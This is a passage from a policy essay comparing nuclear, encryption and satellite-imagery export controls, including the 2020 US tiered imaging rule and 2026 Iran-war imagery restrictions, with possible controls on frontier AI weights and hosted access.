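The cut-off strengthened the British case for building a bomb. In October 1946 ministers discussed whether to pay for a plant to make the explosive material. An official who was present reported that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said he did not want any successor to be spoken to by an American secretary of state as he had just been. In January 1947 ministers decided to build the bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Britain might have built a bomb even without the cut-off, but Bevin's argument was about dependence on Washington.

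Congress loosened its restrictions slowly. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed officials to share some restricted data with other nations once the president had made a formal determination and informed a joint committee, but it still barred them from sharing weapon designs. In July 1958, eight months after Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, Congress let the president share designs too. The amended section, also on govinfo, applies only to a nation that has already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress had in effect adopted the reasoning about substitutes, since keeping a design from a country that already has one prevents little harm.

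Some writers on AI take Britain's experience as advice for allies. The Indian Express notes that Washington relented once Britain had its own expertise, and an Economist leader, reprinted as The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, describes the same episode. France also built a bomb, first tested in February 1960, but got no comparable agreement. American officials distrusted Charles de Gaulle's independent foreign policy, and when they began advising French weapon designers in the 1970s, they did so secretly. A capable French AI model might therefore not be enough to assure France access to American ones.

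Secrecy about nuclear weapon designs is the best example of convergence in these three histories. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had very different institutions, but all of them kept their designs secret. They all understood what a nuclear weapon could do, but they disagreed about which countries could safely have one, and several shared sensitive nuclear technology. The Soviet Union helped China until 1959, France helped Israel build a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that a state is more likely to give such help to a country that threatens a shared enemy, and less likely to give it to one that it could otherwise attack or coerce.

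### Whether new nuclear suppliers restrained themselves

Reactors and fuel plants raised a harder problem than weapon designs, because they had large civilian markets. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and with American heavy water. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy". (Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that show whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons.)

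Kissinger's officials then invited six other suppliers to agree on common export rules. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that by that December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting, while France and Japan had not answered. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, including France.

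About half of the suppliers needed little persuasion to restrict nuclear exports. One of them was the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, which had already been cautious about such exports. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, Canada soon wanted stricter rules than the United States was willing to press for. These responses are good evidence that the danger itself can lead governments to support controls.

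France took months to persuade. It had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and its diplomats feared joining what poorer countries would see as a cartel. President Ford raised the matter with President Giscard d'Estaing in December 1974. The following April, Kissinger promised in writing that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. American officials also saw leverage in France's need for US enriched uranium. They did not know that Giscard had independently become more worried about proliferation, so he may have needed less persuading than they thought. The French account is missing because French law has closed the nuclear files indefinitely.

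The suppliers accepted a weaker agreement to secure French membership. They disagreed about "full-scope" safeguards, under which a customer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, not just the ones it has bought. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show that the group came close to adopting them. British officials believed in 1975 that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. One supplier could therefore weaken the common rule for all seven. The guidelines they agreed on that November called for safeguards on the exported items and for "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology.

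French officials told the British that they would harmonise rules to stop suppliers from undercutting each other for commercial advantage. This is the weakest-link problem from the seller's side, because a company loses less from a restriction that its competitors must also follow.

The group stopped holding full meetings after September 1977. France opposed further talks, and the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. France was persuaded to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but by then Pakistan was enriching uranium instead and buying many of the parts as ordinary industrial goods. Britain had learned by 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that also run lifts, for its centrifuges. The group's guidelines did not cover such dual-use goods. Britain eventually imposed its own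 export control on inverters, then approached five governments whose companies made them and six more whose companies might. A British trade official who accepted the control in October 1978 still had misgivings about its effect on other exports.

The suppliers did not meet again until March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. By April 1992 they had adopted full-scope safeguards and a system for dual-use goods. France joined the NPT that August. Stewart regards this as the moment when the group first worked properly. The danger had been plain since 1974, so the seven original suppliers and their later partners took 18 years to agree on rules that most of the seven had wanted from the start. If a common rule prompted by Mythos took as long, it would arrive in 2044.

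American pressure was essential to creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it later loosened the group's rules too. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, even though India was no less able to make weapons than before.

Becoming a supplier did not always make a country careful. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had run his country's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, though how much his government knew remains disputed. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary looked at American efforts in four cases from the 1970s and found a mixed record. He says this was mainly because Washington often put other interests first and because countries' decisions about making nuclear fuel tended to depend more on underlying trends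 than on American diplomacy.

### Encryption and three answers to the same worry

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. It protects bank transfers and the plans of spies and criminals. An attacker can try every possible key, so security depends partly on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

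For most of the 1990s the United States treated exports of strong encryption much like exports of weapons, but did not restrict its use at home. Companies could easily get permission to sell mass-market software abroad if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, showed how little protection such keys gave by decrypting a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

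President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's lists in late 1996. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of the remaining controls. Companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to customers in nearly every country after a technical review of the product, and programmers could publish their source code online after notifying the government.

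Foreign substitutes were one reason for the retreat. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies complained that they were losing sales for no gain in security. The administration was also losing in court, where a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was protected speech. Americans also needed their foreign partners to have secure communications. The Economist leader in The Straits Times describes a trade-off between keeping allies secure and using secrets for American offensive capabilities.

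Unlike the United States, France restricted the use of encryption at home. A 1990 law required government authorisation to supply or use encryption that kept messages secret. In 1996 Parliament relaxed this rule for users who deposited their keys with an approved third party. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that he would abandon the policy, calling encryption essential to privacy and confidential exchange. By March people could freely use keys of up to 128 bits, and a 2004 law removed the remaining restrictions on use.

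Germany never introduced such limits. Its interior minister, Manfred Kanther, called for legal controls in 1997, but other ministries and German industry opposed him. In June 1999 a new government adopted a policy under which anyone in Germany could make, sell and use encryption. Ministers wanted German companies to compete in the field and promised to review after two years whether strong encryption was hampering the police.

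In 1998, a business in France needed permission to use encryption software that businesses in Germany and the United States could use freely, while an American business needed a licence to send that software to France or Germany. All three governments worried about criminals and foreign spies, but they differed in how much they feared their own citizens' secrecy, how much they valued their companies' exports, and which ministry's view prevailed. An account based on politics and institutions would predict these kinds of differences.

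The United States pressed other countries to adopt encryption rules like its own. It appointed a special envoy for cryptography, David Aaron, who promoted key recovery abroad. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key recovery in their 1997 guidelines. Aaron had more success in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where 33 states agreed in December 1998 to control exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. They dropped that limit two years later. American pressure thus led other states to adopt a similar export rule briefly, but not similar rules on domestic use.

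The three policies became much more alike by 2000 because the French and American governments had loosened theirs. The convergence thesis is about restrictions, but its reasoning can also apply to removing them. If several governments find that a control no longer prevents much harm, they may all drop it at about the same time.

### Satellite laws that followed the satellites

Of the three technologies, satellite imagery seems to fit the convergence thesis best. In 1992, before any private imaging satellite was in orbit, Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which required private operators to get a licence from the Commerce Department. In 1994 the Clinton administration agreed to let companies sell images with a resolution of about one metre, partly because Russia was already selling sharp images. The government kept the power to stop companies from taking or selling images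 during a crisis, a power the industry calls "shutter control". IKONOS, the first private satellite to take images this sharp, went into orbit in September 1999.

Three allies legislated as they gained comparable systems.

| | Law | First high-resolution commercial system under it | How the state controls images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Passed 2005, in force 2007 | RADARSAT-2, December 2007 | Licences; ministers can interrupt service or claim priority for government orders |
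| Germany | In force December 2007 | TerraSAR-X, June 2007 | The seller checks each order against set criteria and refers sensitive ones to the government |
| France | June 2008 | Pléiades, December 2011 | Operators declare their activity, and the government can restrict it |

Each of these governments can limit imagery sales on security grounds, and each wrote its law when a domestic operator was expected or already had satellites in orbit. The thesis predicts this shared action, but the means differ. A German company applies the test to every order itself, while a Canadian company may be able to sell freely until a minister intervenes.

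American pressure partly explains why Canada passed its law. American officials had objected that the planned radar images would be too sharp, and in a 2000 treaty Canada promised to control its commercial satellites much as the United States did. It passed the law in 2005. The German and French laws may have had more to do with domestic concerns, since both countries had forces abroad and military satellite programmes to protect.

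The controls also had a common legal cause. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which all four countries have joined, requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their private companies do in space. NOAA, which issues the US licences, begins its explanation of the American rules with that duty in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). The treaty does not limit how sharp the images that companies sell can be, but a state that has to set up a licensing system anyway can easily add security conditions. No treaty obliges governments to license AI models, so AI controls will need a stronger push from another source.

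### The American rule that follows foreign competition

American restrictions on commercial imaging satellites worked when the United States had most of the satellites. According to NOAA, they stopped working as foreign systems multiplied. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 more, and by the end of that period over 40 other countries had imaging systems in space. American rules may have contributed to this growth, since some companies had apparently set up abroad to avoid them.

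US rules barred American companies from selling radar images sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. If officials relaxed a limit only after a foreign company had passed it, American companies could at best catch up.

In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites by their risk to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule of May 2020 instead sorts satellites by whether customers can already get the same data elsewhere.

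| Tier | Who else sells substantially the same data | Main restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | At least one source outside American licensing, such as a foreign company | Basic conditions only, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Shutter control, and limits on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | As tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions designed for that system |

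The temporary conditions for a tier 3 system last up to a year. They can be extended, usually to no more than three years in total, but the Pentagon or the State Department has to justify each extension. The conditions are meant to give the government time to adapt, for example by hiding or moving equipment that a new kind of satellite could see. A system drops to a lower tier when a competitor catches up. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), a continuously updated but unofficial online version of the federal regulations.

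A satellite that could reveal American troop positions can therefore fall into tier 1 if a foreign company sells equally good pictures. The drafters accepted that such a satellite might do harm, but concluded that they could not prevent the harm by restricting it. This official policy follows the model of substitutes, but it also reflects the department's other aim of making the United States the "flag of choice" for satellite companies, so commercial interests were part of the reasoning from the start.

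One restriction exists for political reasons. Since 1996 American law has kept companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources. No other country has this protection, and it applies in every tier. Foreign competition still determines how strict the restriction is. The limit stood at 2 metres for years, and officials changed it to 0.4 metres in 2020.

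### Satellite pictures in the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, tested how effective American restrictions on satellite imagery still were. The California company Planet Labs first delayed new images of parts of the region by four days. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that on 9 March Planet announced a 14-day delay, which it described as its own decision. In April it withheld images indefinitely at the US government's request, according to the same newspaper's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet said officials had asked all providers to do the same, but its competitor Vantor said nobody had contacted it. Vantor had already limited some images under its own policy.

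A request needs no legal authority. If Planet's satellites are in tier 1, officials could not have ordered shutter control under its licence. Both companies also have contracts with the US government (CBS News, *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*, 2026), which makes a request harder to refuse. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two months later began with a similar request. The Pentagon had also avoided the need for a shutter control order earlier, during the war in Afghanistan in 2001, by buying exclusive rights to IKONOS images of the area.

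Meanwhile the Chinese company MizarVision was posting labelled pictures of American aircraft and ships on social media. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* reports that Iran later attacked some of the places shown, though that does not prove Iran used the pictures. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that American defence intelligence officials concluded that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the company's data to plan strikes. In September The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had obtained images from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American servicemen.

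On 8 May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. MizarVision used the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement.

According to IBTimes UK, MizarVision operated no satellites. It bought pictures, some from Western companies, and used AI to identify what was in them. So the foreign substitute that seemed to defeat the restriction may have come partly from Western suppliers, and stricter checks on buyers could have reduced that supply. Withholding pictures from everyone also affected people who posed no threat. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, said the decision seemed to limit what the American public could learn more than it affected events on the battlefield. She pointed out that Planet's pictures had helped show the damage to an Iranian school.

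Planet had begun restoring its Middle East imagery by early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported.

### Which of these technologies AI resembles

Four features help explain why nuclear controls lasted and encryption controls did not: how easily people can copy the technology, how many producers there are, how much civilian revenue depends on it, and whether a supplier can see how customers use it. AI needs two rows in the comparison, one for model weights and one for hosted access, because the two differ on several of these features.

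| | Ease of copying | Producers | Civilian revenue | Can anyone watch its use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology | Hard; needs large plants and scarce material | Seven states in the first suppliers' group | Large contracts with a small number of buyers | Yes, where inspectors have access |
| Encryption software | Very easy | Companies in 35 countries outside the US by 1999 | Spread through most software and online trade | No |
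| Satellite imagery | Easy for pictures, hard for satellites | More than 40 countries besides the US by 2020 | Significant, though governments are major customers | The seller sees orders but not resale |
| Published AI weights | Very easy | Several countries, some months behind the leaders | Mostly indirect | No |
| Hosted access to frontier AI | Hard, apart from distillation | A few American companies in the lead | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Yes, but customers can hide who they are |

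Published weights are most like encryption software. Anyone can copy them, many people have lawful uses for them, and a government cannot get them back. If the comparison holds, a control on publication will last only while no foreign developer publishes something as good. But AI models keep improving, so a leading state can always have a newer one to restrict. An encryption method that was strong enough in 2000 may still be strong enough today, so once foreigners had one, the United States had little left to withhold. Encryption also mostly protects its user, and by releasing it Washington lost the ability to read foreign messages. A model that writes cyberattacks can harm people who have never used it, which gives governments more reason to keep trying to control publication.

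Hosted access is more like satellite imagery. The developer sees each request and can refuse it, delay it or check the customer. A customer can also misuse what it gets in ways the supplier cannot see, as MizarVision did by analysing purchased pictures and as a laboratory does through distillation. But a delay protects more with imagery than with hosted AI, because a picture of parked aircraft loses most of its value once the aircraft have left, while a flaw in a hospital's network remains useful to an attacker until somebody fixes it.

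If the 2020 satellite rule had applied to AI models, Mythos Preview might have been in tier 3 in April 2026, as a capability that nobody else sold, and officials could have imposed temporary conditions. By June, if GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5, both models would have been in tier 2. Neither would have dropped to tier 1, since GLM-5.2's lower scores suggest that it was not yet a full substitute. The government could have restricted the two tier 2 models for a time, but it would have had to restrict both, because customers of one could have moved to the other. The Commerce Department restricted only one. And if open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber, as AISI estimates, even a condition that lasted the standard year would often remain in force after it had stopped being useful.

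Producing frontier models is more like producing nuclear technology, because it depends on scarce equipment that a few countries make. States that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines could impose joint controls, much as the nuclear suppliers did. But a centrifuge plant has few uses apart from enriching uranium, while a data centre serves millions of ordinary customers, and AI laboratories have far more foreign revenue to lose than reactor builders did in 1975. Nobody can yet measure a model's ability to do harm the way nuclear inspectors can measure uranium. The nuclear suppliers quickly agreed on a list of dangerous items in 1975, but the American and Chinese governments have not published an agreed list for AI.

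The Economist leader expects a hierarchy in which the United States keeps the best models for itself, lets allies have the next best and sells limited versions to everyone else. It compares this to the F-22 fighter, which Washington never exported, and the F-35, which allies can buy. The choice of approved users for Mythos 5 in late June was an early sign of a similar hierarchy. But the United States could keep the F-22 to itself because aircraft are hard to copy and no allied company was selling a close rival. This would be harder with AI models if a foreign laboratory published one nearly as good every few months.

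A suppliers' group for frontier models would also need to include the supplier most willing to sell. For nuclear technology in 1975, that was France, and the United States could offer it enriched uranium, a place among the nuclear powers and a veto. For open-weight models, it is now China, which has less reason to accept American terms. If the group worked by consensus, as the nuclear suppliers' group did, China could block any rules stricter than it wanted.
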